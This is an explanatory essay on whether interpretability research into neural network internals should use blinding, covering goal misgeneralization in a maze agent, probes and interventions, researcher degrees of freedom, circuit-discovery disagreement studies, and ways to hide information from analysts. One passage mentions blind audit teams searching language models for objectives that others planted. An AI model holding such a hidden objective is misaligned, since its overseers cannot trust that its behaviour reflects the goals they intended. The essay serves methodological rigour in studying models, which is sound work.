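# Should exploratory research on neural network internals be blinded?

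## Network internals, exploratory research and blinding: the basic ideas

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design a network's training, but they do not write the resulting program. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and hardly anyone, including the developers, can tell from those numbers how the network works. The 29-author review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the research as a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, test the proposal, and go back if it fails.

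Blinding, a much older idea, means withholding from a person information that could bias a measurement, an analysis or a judgement. The first known blind experiment dates from 1784, when a French royal commission blindfolded mesmerists, who then failed to identify objects that the commissioners had filled with "vital fluid". In clinical trials today, patients and the people who assess them commonly don't know who received the drug. Physicists often settle their analysis before they look at the result.

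Interpretability researchers mostly work without blinding. They tend to know what they hope to find, and they choose their analysis as they go. The dispute is over whether they should use blinding, and for which parts of their work.

### An agent in a maze

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent, drawn as a mouse, moved through randomly generated mazes and earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When the researchers later put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

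The corner is a proxy goal, meaning one that coincided with the intended goal in training and that the agent may have learned instead. Langosco and colleagues call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization. Under their formal definition, the agent must collect little reward in the new environment, and its path must be more probable, on average, if we assume it is optimising some reward function than if we assume it is a device with no objective. The second condition rules out an agent that blunders into walls because it is incompetent, not because it has the wrong goal. The definition does not require a badly written reward. The reward in the maze was correct, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, stresses that the failure can occur even when all the training feedback is correct.

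Watching the agent does not always show which proxy it has learned. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a coin that always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent's subsequent behaviour was consistent with both "move right" and "move to the tall wall", and the researchers needed further tests to favour "move right". Such ambiguities are one reason to examine a network's internals.

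### Reading the internals

When the maze agent receives an image of a maze, its network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces a move. Activations change with every input, while the weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent from this line of work and concentrated on one layer with 32,768 activations.

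If a researcher suspects that the network represents where the cheese is, she can train a probe, a small separate model that takes the activations as input and predicts the cheese's position. If the probe does well on mazes it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the cheese, but the network may not use that information. Sharkey and colleagues therefore suggest using probes to generate hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

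A probe can also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, in a maze task, a probe for travel time scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a learned representation, on the goal's bare coordinates, and on an untrained random projection. Because the probe did about equally well on all three, its score can't show what the network learned. Careful studies therefore include a comparison to separate what the network represents from what the probe computes, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for an agent that pushes boxes.

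The choice of score matters too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to locate the goal's square in the activations of a language model navigating a grid. The probes found the true square 83 to 99 per cent of the time, but they also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. Anyone who saw only that accuracy range would imagine a much sharper internal map than the probes recovered.

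A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "cheese here". Researchers have no agreed formal definition. Many treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the activations **x** on a given input as a sum:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here **b** is a constant offset, each **d** is the direction for one feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is active on the input. If one direction represented cheese in the upper left, its *f* would be large when cheese was there and close to zero otherwise.

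A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. In the maze agent, it might consist of the parts that detect the cheese, those that relate it to the walls, and those that turn the result into a move. Researchers judge a circuit mainly by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour under a stated test. The test must be stated because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, faithfulness scores depend on how the researcher carries it out.

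### Changing the internals

To learn whether the network uses its cheese activations, the researcher has to alter them and watch what the agent does. Altering them is called an intervention, and three kinds are common.

Ablation deletes activations, typically by setting them to zero. If the ablated activations normally draw the agent towards the cheese, the agent should now reach the cheese less often and perhaps go to the corner instead.

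Patching replaces activations with values from a different input. The researcher runs the network on a maze with cheese in the lower left, saves the values, and inserts them while the network processes a maze with cheese in the middle. If the saved values encode the cheese's position, the agent should head for the lower left instead of the middle.

Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations, or subtracts it, to push behaviour in a particular direction. For example, a researcher might record the activations for the same maze with and without cheese, compute the difference, and subtract it on later runs. If the agent then behaves as if the cheese were gone, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cheese.

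Interventions can support causal claims, which probes alone cannot. But as Sharkey and colleagues note, a perturbation can put a network in a state that never occurred in training and so cause odd behaviour. An agent that fails to reach the cheese after an ablation may have stopped seeking cheese or lost its ability to navigate.

The researcher makes choices at every step. She picks the layer, the mazes and the strength of the push, and decides how close the agent must get before its path counts as "heading for the cheese". According to Sharkey and colleagues, people who search for circuits rely on intuition for such choices, and alternate between hypotheses and experiments until the explanation satisfies them. These researchers' papers usually present only the final explanation, without describing how they reached it.

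### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Work of that sort is exploratory research: it looks for patterns and forms hypotheses, and the analysis is free to change along the way. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis that the researcher stated beforehand, with an analysis that she fixed before seeing the result. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, compared the definitions in use in psychology, biology, medicine and elsewhere, and found that most share a few elements. Three of them serve as separate marks of a confirmatory study:

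- The researcher stated the hypothesis before the study.
- She fixed the analysis before the study.
- The data differ from those that gave rise to the hypothesis.

A study can have any one of these features without the others. Suppose a researcher is convinced from the outset that some part of the maze network tracks the cheese, and she searches layer after layer, using the same hundred familiar mazes, until she finds a part that does. She has a prior hypothesis, but no fixed analysis or new data. A second researcher runs a script on those mazes that correlates every activation with the position of every object, and he never changes its settings. His analysis is fixed, but he predicted nothing and the mazes are old. A third generates mazes that nobody has seen and browses the activations for anything striking. This researcher has new data, but no hypothesis or plan. They could honestly describe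 their studies as hypothesis-driven, systematic and based on fresh data, respectively, but none of them has run a confirmatory test.

It can even be unclear whether a hypothesis was stated beforehand. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) observes that a hypothesis can be new to the researcher who forms it after seeing her data, even though other people have known it for years. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with the idea that an agent might learn a location instead of an object. A newcomer to the maze might conjecture a corner goal only after watching the agent drift to the corner, although the field already had the idea. If the worry is that she bent her analysis to suit what she saw, the relevant question is when she formed the hypothesis herself.

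Lange and colleagues regard both exploratory and confirmatory research as essential, place them on a continuum, and add that one study may contain both. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), which concerns research on language processing, says that exploratory work doesn't need to be registered in advance because its purpose is to get a sense of what is possible. Problems arise when researchers present an exploratory finding as confirmatory. Lange and colleagues think this happens often in research on statistical methods, and Sharkey and colleagues say that people in their own field have commonly conflated hypotheses with conclusions.

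### Blinding, preregistration and held-out data

Researchers can protect a test from their own expectations in several ways, which are easily confused. Blinding hides information. In preregistration, a researcher commits to her hypotheses, tests and pass criteria by recording them, with a date, before she sees the relevant data. Held-out data are data she sets aside during exploration and uses only for the final test.

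*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used blinding to compare methods for generating images that show what a feature responds to. Six raters (four people and two AI models) looked at sets of four images, described what each set had in common, and scored its clarity from 1 to 4. The sets had no labels, so a rater could not favour a method by name. A team could blind raters this way without a dated plan or a reserve of features.

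A team can preregister a study without blinding anyone or holding back data. For example, a team that has read about the maze agent but never run it could deposit a dated document that names the activations it will delete, the number of mazes it will use and the threshold for success, such as a fall of one third in visits to the cheese. It would then collect all its data at once and analyse them with every label visible. Because the team had done no earlier exploration, it would have no exploratory data to hold back.

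Held-out data can also be used on its own. A researcher generates 5,000 mazes, sets aside 1,000 of them and explores the rest freely. At the end, she checks whether her account of the agent still holds on the mazes she set aside. She knows where the cheese is in each maze, and she has not written down what would count as failure.

In practice these safeguards overlap. Researchers are meant to register a plan before they see the data, whether or not the data come from a reserve. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of geometric structure inside the language model Gemma, set out its hypotheses, analysis and decision rule in writing before anyone inspected the measurements. The result went against the prediction. Because the rule was already fixed, readers have less reason to suspect that someone steered the analysis towards a surprise, although a fixed rule cannot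 show that the study measured the right thing.

A commitment also does not forbid exploration. *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) describes unplanned analyses as generally desirable in a preregistered study because they can inspire the next confirmatory study. But readers need to be able to tell unplanned analyses from planned ones. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) has researchers declare each analysis as hypothesis-testing or hypothesis-generating and disclose their pilot work. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one has not necessarily done anything wrong, but should report all fifteen.

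### The question

Interpretability research can't all be blinded, because researchers can't explore what they aren't allowed to see. A more useful question is which claims about network internals should face a blinded test, at what stage of the research, and with what trade-offs.

Some claims have greater practical consequences than others. "This activation rises when cheese is near" is a modest observation, while "this agent pursues cheese and will go on doing so elsewhere" is something a developer might act on. The stage of the research also matters, because a blinded test can come too early. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes a preliminary stage in which the researchers had planned a blinded causal test of a language model, to be run only if the model passed a strict check that it could do the tasks at all. The model failed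 the check, and they stopped there. A blinded test also takes time and labour, and it may hide the oddity that would have led to a discovery.

One of the two current answers draws on fields that have already faced this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the situation in interpretability to the replication crisis in psychology, where questionable practices had produced many false positives, and calls for the field to develop its own methodological safeguards. Advocates of blinding want it to be one of these safeguards.

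The other answer is "not yet". In their March 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn describe interpretability as a field without an established paradigm, whose first task is to find out which hypotheses are worth considering. On that view, there is still little to confirm, and strict testing may hinder the search for hypotheses. A character in the dialogue *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) has a similar worry: if preregistration becomes a badge of honour, supervisors will steer their students away from exploratory work.

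## The case for blinding: how freedom in analysis produces false findings

The case for blinding rests on four premises:

1. Researchers can analyse network internals in many defensible ways.
2. The way they choose changes the conclusion.
3. Researchers who can see the results tend to choose, often without knowing it, the analysis that suits their expectation.
4. Hiding the result while they choose breaks that link.

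If all four premises are true, some published claims about network internals result from how researchers chose among analyses, and blinding would have prevented them. Each premise needs its own test, because it is easy to mistake proof of one for proof of another. For example, an experiment can show that two settings give different answers without showing how researchers choose between them.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

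The argument comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices about data, measures and analysis that a researcher can make after starting a study. She can choose whether to collect more data, exclude odd observations or adjust for a person's age. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, Simmons and colleagues found that some researchers discarded reaction times under 100 milliseconds as too fast, while others used cut-offs of 150, 200 or 300. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one she ends up with.

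To show how much damage such choices can do, they ran an experiment that appeared to show that listening to a song made people younger. Twenty students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental track. According to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, and the difference was statistically significant. (Psychologists call a result significant when data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no effect.) Everything in the write-up was true, but it left a lot out. The researchers had tested 34 students and played some of them a third song. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. They had also asked several other questions, including the age of each student's father, and without adjusting for the father's age, the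 difference was far from significant.

Suppose a researcher tests 20 layers of a maze-solving network for a link with the position of the cheese, and none of them has one. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the probability that all 20 come out negative is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. She therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

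Alternative analyses of the same data aren't independent, so the chance of a false finding is harder to calculate. Simmons and colleagues estimated it by simulating 15,000 samples of pure noise. A researcher who could choose between two related outcome measures, or average them, found a false effect 9.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. The rate was 7.7 per cent with the option of adding ten more people per group if the first test found no effect, 11.7 with the option of adjusting for gender, and 12.6 with the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions. A researcher with all four options found a false effect 60.7 per cent of the time, about as often as one who ran 20 independent tests.

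### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that running only one analysis, as many researchers would say they did, is no defence if different data would have led the researcher to a different analysis. The forking paths are the analyses she might have run had the data been different.

Gelman and Loken write *y* for the data, φ for the set of analytic choices, and *T* for the test. A researcher who fixes her choices in advance computes *T*(*y*; φ). One who tries many analyses and reports the best computes *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)), which people call fishing. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), a single test whose details they settled after looking at the data.

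A researcher can raise her false-positive rate without deliberately searching for a result, even if she runs only one test. Suppose she wants to know whether either of two layers tracks the cheese, and neither does. She plots the activations, sees that the first layer looks more promising, and tests only that layer. Had the second looked better, she would have tested the second. If she reliably picks the layer with the stronger apparent link, her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, the same as if she had tested both layers and reported the better one.

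Starting with a hypothesis doesn't solve the problem either, because one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. Gelman and Loken discuss a study in which Beall and Tracy reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. Beall and Tracy told critics that they had set out to test that one idea. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that a pattern in red alone, in pink alone, or with a different choice of days would also have fitted it. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, which they counted as fertile, with all other days. Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 in a similar study published in the same journal that year.

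"The network represents the cheese" leaves at least as much room for interpretation. The representation could be one activation or a direction across many, and it could encode the cheese's place in the maze or its distance from the mouse. A researcher who found any of these would feel that she had confirmed what she had thought all along.

Gelman and Loken acknowledge that forking paths do little harm when real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is precise. Their examples were small, noisy studies of people. An interpretability researcher can generate thousands of mazes and measure every activation exactly, so a sceptic could fairly ask whether forking paths are a problem for her at all.

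### The best of a thousand channels

A researcher who searches widely over few inputs can find a correlation by chance. Suppose she records 1,000 channels, each of which gives one number per maze, and correlates each channel with how far to the right the cheese lies. None of the channels is related to the cheese. Over 100 mazes, the correlation for an unrelated channel scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1 (one divided by the square root of the number of mazes). The highest of 1,000 independent values is typically a little more than three standard deviations above the average, so her best channel will correlate with the cheese's position at about 0.3.

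If she had chosen a single channel beforehand, a correlation that high would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. But she checked a thousand channels, so she should expect about one to correlate that strongly by chance. When she measures the same channel on 100 new mazes, the correlation will be about zero, give or take 0.1.

Real searches can be larger. If the 32,768 activations in Mini and colleagues' layer were all independent, the best unrelated one would reach about 0.4 over 100 mazes. (Activations in a real network overlap in what they respond to, so the true figure would be lower.)

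Researchers can easily catch this error by testing on held-out mazes, and a larger sample shrinks it. Over 10,000 mazes, the best of 1,000 unrelated channels would correlate at only about 0.03. But two defensible analyses of the same network can disagree no matter how many inputs the researcher runs, and that may be the bigger problem in interpretability.

### How much the choices matter

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried to measure such disagreement. The study starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. If a provider included a circuit in that documentation, a second competent analyst using the same tool on the same system should reach a compatible account. Mahale preregistered a test of whether that would happen.

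The system was GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often use for such work. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Automated tools search for the circuit by scoring the model's 32,491 internal connections, or edges, and keeping the important ones. Mahale varied seven aspects of that search:

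- the objective that the tool uses to score edges (seven options)
- what replaces the activations that it deletes (seven)
- how the analyst alters the prompts that supply replacement values (four)
- the metric for judging the circuit (four)
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size (three)
- the form of the prompt (two)
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts (five)

Every option came from a published implementation. Two of the replacement methods don't use altered prompts, so the grid had fewer combinations than the full product of the seven numbers. It had 18,480, which Mahale calls specifications. One of the scoring objectives crashed on the software library's own standard task. Mahale left it broken because the library was part of what the study was testing, so 15,840 specifications remained.

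A fixed script turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. The main version says whether the behaviour depends mostly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. That gives nine possible statements. The main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different statements:

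*F* = 1 − Σ *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Here *N* is the number of specifications and *n*_c is the number that lead to statement *c*. The sum counts the ordered pairs that agree, and the denominator counts all ordered pairs. If six of ten specifications pointed to early layers and four to late layers, 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42 of the 90 pairs would agree, and the flip rate would be 53 per cent. With nine statements the flip rate can't go much above 89 per cent, even if the specifications are spread evenly. Mahale had decided in advance to count anything clearly above 20 per cent as instability.

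The flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement (early layers, distributed) came from 41.1 per cent of the specifications, and the second most common (late layers, sparse) came from 28.5 per cent. These two statements contradict each other about where in the model the computation happens.

| Pairs compared | Content of the statement | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All | Layers and size | 73.2% |
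| Same metric | Layers and size | 59.4% |
| All | Layers only | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | Layers only | 27.1% |

The choice of metric mattered most, yet pairs that used the same metric still disagreed 59.4 per cent of the time. Agreeing on any one of the other six choices lowered the rate of disagreement by at most about three percentage points, and agreeing on the random seed lowered it by less than a tenth of a point. Because the disagreement came from the methods, drawing a new sample of prompts hardly changed it, and more data would not resolve it.

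The 73.2 per cent figure needs careful handling because it comes from an unbalanced set of specifications. Only 7,561 of the 15,840 specifications produced a statement. In the other 52.3 per cent, no circuit met the threshold that Mahale had set in advance. The failure rate was 0.3 per cent for comprehensiveness, which usually measures how far performance drops when the analyst removes the circuit, and 77.9 per cent for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52 per cent of the surviving specifications, although it made up only 25 per cent of the original design. Mahale knew about the imbalance before locking the plan and reports it openly.

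The circuits also ranged in size from 10 edges to 10,000, and a tiny circuit will naturally be described differently from a huge one. The last row of the table therefore compares only circuits of equal size and ignores size in the statement, and 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagree about which layers matter. Size also affects Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4 per cent of the edges that appear in either one. A 10-edge circuit wholly inside a 10,000-edge one would score 0.1 per cent on that measure, although the two would be compatible.

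Even the 27.1 per cent figure is less solid than it looks. Mahale breaks down a nearly identical calculation, with a flip rate of 27.5 per cent, by circuit size. The breakdown implies that almost nine in ten of the disagreeing pairs are pairs of 10-edge circuits. The smallest circuits get the task right about 51 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. A competent analyst might well decline to report such a circuit, even though each setting that produced it appears in published code. At 1,000 and 2,000 edges, however, more than half of the pairs disagree, so the instability isn't confined to useless circuits. The disagreement disappears at 5,000 edges and above, but only because circuits that large touch nearly everything and always get the same description.

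Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of edges of matching size. At first sight the result was alarming: statements from random circuits flipped on 67.7 per cent of pairs, so they were more stable than statements from discovered ones. That too was an effect of size. A random draw of 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 of the model's components and can lead to only one statement. Among circuits of equal size the order reverses, with 27.5 per cent for discovered circuits and 42.3 per cent for random ones. The search therefore does find something real about the model. (Random circuits inside a trained model are a different baseline from networks with random weights, for which, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports, standard methods can also produce plausible explanations.)

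This is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task. Mahale had preregistered a repeat on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026. Until someone runs it, the existence of large disagreement is better established than any particular percentage.

A second study suggests that even a small analysis choice can change a finding. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares an ordinary model with a sparse one, which had three quarters of its weights held at zero. Both were trained to predict steps in simple logical proofs. To test whether they used the same circuit, Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads (components that move information between words) in each model and computed the overlap, where 0 means no heads in common and 1 means identical lists. The overlap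 was 0.666. But many heads had tied scores, and the code broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and the scores were unchanged. A reader would have concluded that the two models share most of a mechanism or almost none of it, depending on a default that few people would think to report.

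Sheng and Fu also found conclusions that held up. They ranked three training regimes by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. So the second premise is true of only some claims about internals, and a researcher usually can't tell which ones until she varies the analysis.

### Different circuits, same mechanism?

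The disagreement may be harmless. A network may have several redundant routes to the same answer, and two searches may report different ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case that this happens.

The researchers used a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some distracting words, then A B C, and must produce D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which suggested that they were specialised. But the specialisation disappeared when the researchers tested what the circuits did. Edges found only in one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent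 as much as on their own. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges recurred in all three extractions for a band, yet the circuits did equally well on one another's test data.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small models that followed two separate rules depending on a cue, and the tests detected the difference. The researchers conclude that search methods sample from a family of interchangeable circuits, and that a difference in structure is not enough to show a difference in mechanism.

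If that were also true of Mahale's circuits, the flip rate would only measure which member of the family each search had happened to pick. Mahale's reply is to look at which individual prompts each circuit gets right. Two circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, counting a prompt as agreement if both got it right or both got it wrong. Some agreement is inevitable, however. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

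κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected if each circuit kept its accuracy but the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

The reply is partly persuasive but doesn't settle the matter. Two circuits that are both close to guessing, as the smallest ones are, will have unrelated successes whatever the mechanism. If both are right 95 per cent of the time, kappa depends on whether they fail on the same few prompts, which reveals little about how they handle the rest. The evidence for a shared mechanism needs the same caution. Makou and colleagues report that, in all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. But the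 average accuracy of those circuits ranged from 88 to 96 per cent, depending on the model, and circuits that accurate would agree on 79 to 92 per cent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The transfer tests are much better evidence for a shared mechanism than the raw agreement.

Another difference between the two studies is that Makou and colleagues kept to one main search method and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method. Makou and colleagues also tried a method from the family that Mahale used. In the larger models, its circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for circuits of the same size from their main method. Changing the inputs may not affect the mechanism, while changing the method may produce circuits that work differently or barely work.

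Who is right may not matter for the second premise. Even if all the circuits reflect one mechanism, a researcher who reports that "early layers" perform the computation contradicts a colleague who reports that "late layers" do, and each has concluded more from a single circuit than it can support.

### Do researchers choose what suits them?

Mahale's study can't show whether researchers choose analyses based on the results, because a script ran every specification and nobody preferred one result to another. At one point Mahale declines to pick a new statistical estimator after seeing the results, because doing so "is the behaviour this paper documents". However, the paper documents only the freedom that makes this behaviour possible.

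Among Mahale's surviving specifications, 47.9 per cent point to early layers and 43.6 per cent to late ones, which leaves analysts a lot of room to find what they expect. An analyst who expects late layers, and who tries specifications at random until one agrees with her, has an 82 per cent chance of success within three tries. An analyst who expects early layers has an 86 per cent chance. Both could then write honest papers about the analysis that gave the result they expected.

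The direct evidence that researchers behave like this comes from the behavioural sciences. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec in which about 70 per cent of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results. They also cite many experiments in which people interpreted ambiguous information in whatever way served them and felt justified in doing so, which suggests that researchers can be biased without noticing it. Simmons and colleagues include themselves among the scientists who often give in to the pressure to publish.

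Other evidence is indirect. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* cites the Open Science Collaboration's attempt to repeat published psychology studies, in which 97 per cent of the original studies but only 36 per cent of the repeats reported significant results. It also cites findings that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Biased choices by researchers would produce both patterns, but so would journals rejecting null results, even if the researchers were unbiased. Researchers who preregister may also differ from those who don't in the questions they choose or the care they take.

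One reason to extend the argument from psychologists to people who study neural networks is that repeated attempts take so little time and money. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that the need to recruit and pay participants limits repeated attempts in human experiments, whereas another run with an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies. The paper illustrates the danger with a test of anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, and a researcher could have picked three models that all seemed to confirm the effect. That experiment concerned behaviour, but rerunning an analysis of a small network's activations also takes little time and money.

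Sharkey and colleagues describe circuit researchers who keep working until an explanation satisfies them. This is in effect a stopping rule based on the result, and whether it produces bias depends on what satisfies them. A researcher who stops when the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on a demanding test runs much less risk of bias than one who stops when the circuit looks the way she expected.

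The third premise is therefore plausible for interpretability and well supported in neighbouring fields, but the size of the effect is unknown. Neither Mahale's numbers nor Sheng and Fu's help to estimate it.

### What hiding the result would achieve

The core of the fourth premise is mathematically sound. In the example with two layers, the false-positive rate rose to 9.75 per cent because the researcher chose the layer that looked better. If she had tossed a coin, or chosen the later layer on principle, the rate would have stayed at 5 per cent. Freedom to choose raises the rate only when the choice depends on the result.

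Preregistration removes the dependence by making her choose before she has data. Blinding lets her look at the data first, provided that what she sees carries no information about how the test will come out. Suppose she has deleted some activations in a maze agent and needs to decide how close to the cheese the agent must get to count as reaching it. She can study the paths from all the runs, notice that the agent often stops one square short, and set the cut-off accordingly. As long as she can't tell which runs had the deletion, she can't set the cut-off to favour her hypothesis.

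Blinding addresses the third premise but not the second, because it can't make defensible analyses agree. If two blinded analysts each drew one of Mahale's surviving specifications at random, their statements would still differ 73.2 per cent of the time. Neither analyst would have steered the analysis towards a preferred answer, but a reader who saw only one report wouldn't know how much the result depended on which specification was drawn.

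This may be why the people who identified the problem recommended a different remedy. Simmons and colleagues asked researchers to list every variable they collected, report every condition, and show the results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. They accepted exploratory work if researchers reported it as exploratory or followed it with an exact repeat of the analysis that had worked. Mahale proposes that anyone who files a claim about a circuit should run the whole range of defensible specifications and report what share of them support the claim. Both proposals address the second premise directly, and for a small model they require only modest computing.

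But someone has to decide which analyses belong in the range. An analyst who already knows that one metric favours her claim can find reasons to call the others indefensible, just as the psychologists could find reasons for a cut-off of 200 milliseconds. Mahale guarded against this by fixing the list before the main run. A researcher who has already spent months looking at her network can't do that, so a colleague who hasn't seen the results may be the best person to decide which analyses to include.

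## What can be hidden from an interpretability researcher, and which errors that prevents

*Many hands make tight work* (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2015) describes a large trial in which 29 research teams received the same data and were asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The researchers rated one another's methods from anonymous descriptions that left out the results, then had time to revise their own analyses. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. Hiding the results kept raters from favoring a method because of what it found, but it didn't show them which method was best. They still disagreed about that after a later discussion in which they could see everyone's results.

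Besides results, a team can hide from an interpretability researcher which network she is examining, what its developers trained it to do, and what her colleagues hope she will find. Another person or a computer program holds the key, the record that links the disguised material to the original.

| Hidden information | Hidden from | Key holder | Bias it removes | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
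| Which network is trained and which is a control | Person who analyses the activations | Colleague who relabels the files | Accepting a faint pattern in the trained network and dismissing the same pattern in the control | The networks behave differently, or their activations differ in size |
| The goal that training instilled | Team that investigates the network | Team that trained it | Finding the goal one expected | Behaviour on unusual inputs, or a look at the training data |
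| The hypothesis | Person who labels features | Researcher who proposed it | Reading the hoped-for meaning into ambiguous examples | Leading questions, or a telling choice of examples |
| The outcome of an intervention | Person who chooses the settings | Data manager or computer program | Choosing settings that favour the hypothesis | A known baseline, or a plot that shows the effect |

### Hiding the network, the goal and the hypothesis

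Suppose a colleague gives the researcher activations from the trained maze agent and from a control network with the same design but random weights. If she knows which is which, she may accept a faint "cheese" pattern in the trained agent and dismiss an equally faint one in the control. Without labels, she has to apply the same standard to both.

However, a researcher can easily recognise an agent with random weights, because a single path shows it blundering around the maze. *Rigor Me This*, a set of criteria for laboratory studies, mentions a similar problem in drug experiments, where the experimenter can sometimes tell which group is receiving the drug from the colour or smell of the solution. The key holder can withhold the agent's paths, but the random weights may still be recognisable from activations of an unusual size.

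Subtler controls are less likely to reveal that they are controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, including partly trained networks and trained networks with one randomised block. Researchers can also rotate the activations, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them but mixes up the individual numbers. A rotated copy can test claims about single activations but not claims about directions, because a linear probe does equally well on the copy and the original.

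Clinical researchers check whether blinding worked by asking participants which treatment they think they received, as *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* describes. An interpretability team could similarly ask a researcher which networks she thinks are trained and which are controls. If a coin toss decides the status of each of 20 networks, a researcher who is only guessing will get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time. She should answer before she begins the main analysis, because a correct answer at the end may only mean that she has discovered what distinguishes a trained network. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* warns that small changes in the responses can change the conclusion about whether blinding worked, and *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (2025) recommends reporting the degree of blinding with a margin of error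 instead of a pass or fail.

One team trains the agent, and a second team investigates it without being told the goal. Blind audit teams work this way when they search language models for objectives that others have planted. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, a psychology project, many laboratories analysed experiments they had not designed. The project's researchers say this let them draw much stronger conclusions than if the designers had analysed their own data.

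In the maze, the agent's behaviour would again reveal the hidden information. An investigator who moves the cheese and sees the agent walk to the empty corner learns a great deal about its goal without examining any activations. To test what the internals alone reveal, the training team would have to limit investigators to mazes where every candidate goal produces the same path, such as those with cheese in the upper right corner. This restriction is artificial, but a developer faces much the same situation when a network has not yet been given inputs on which its possible goals would produce different behaviour.

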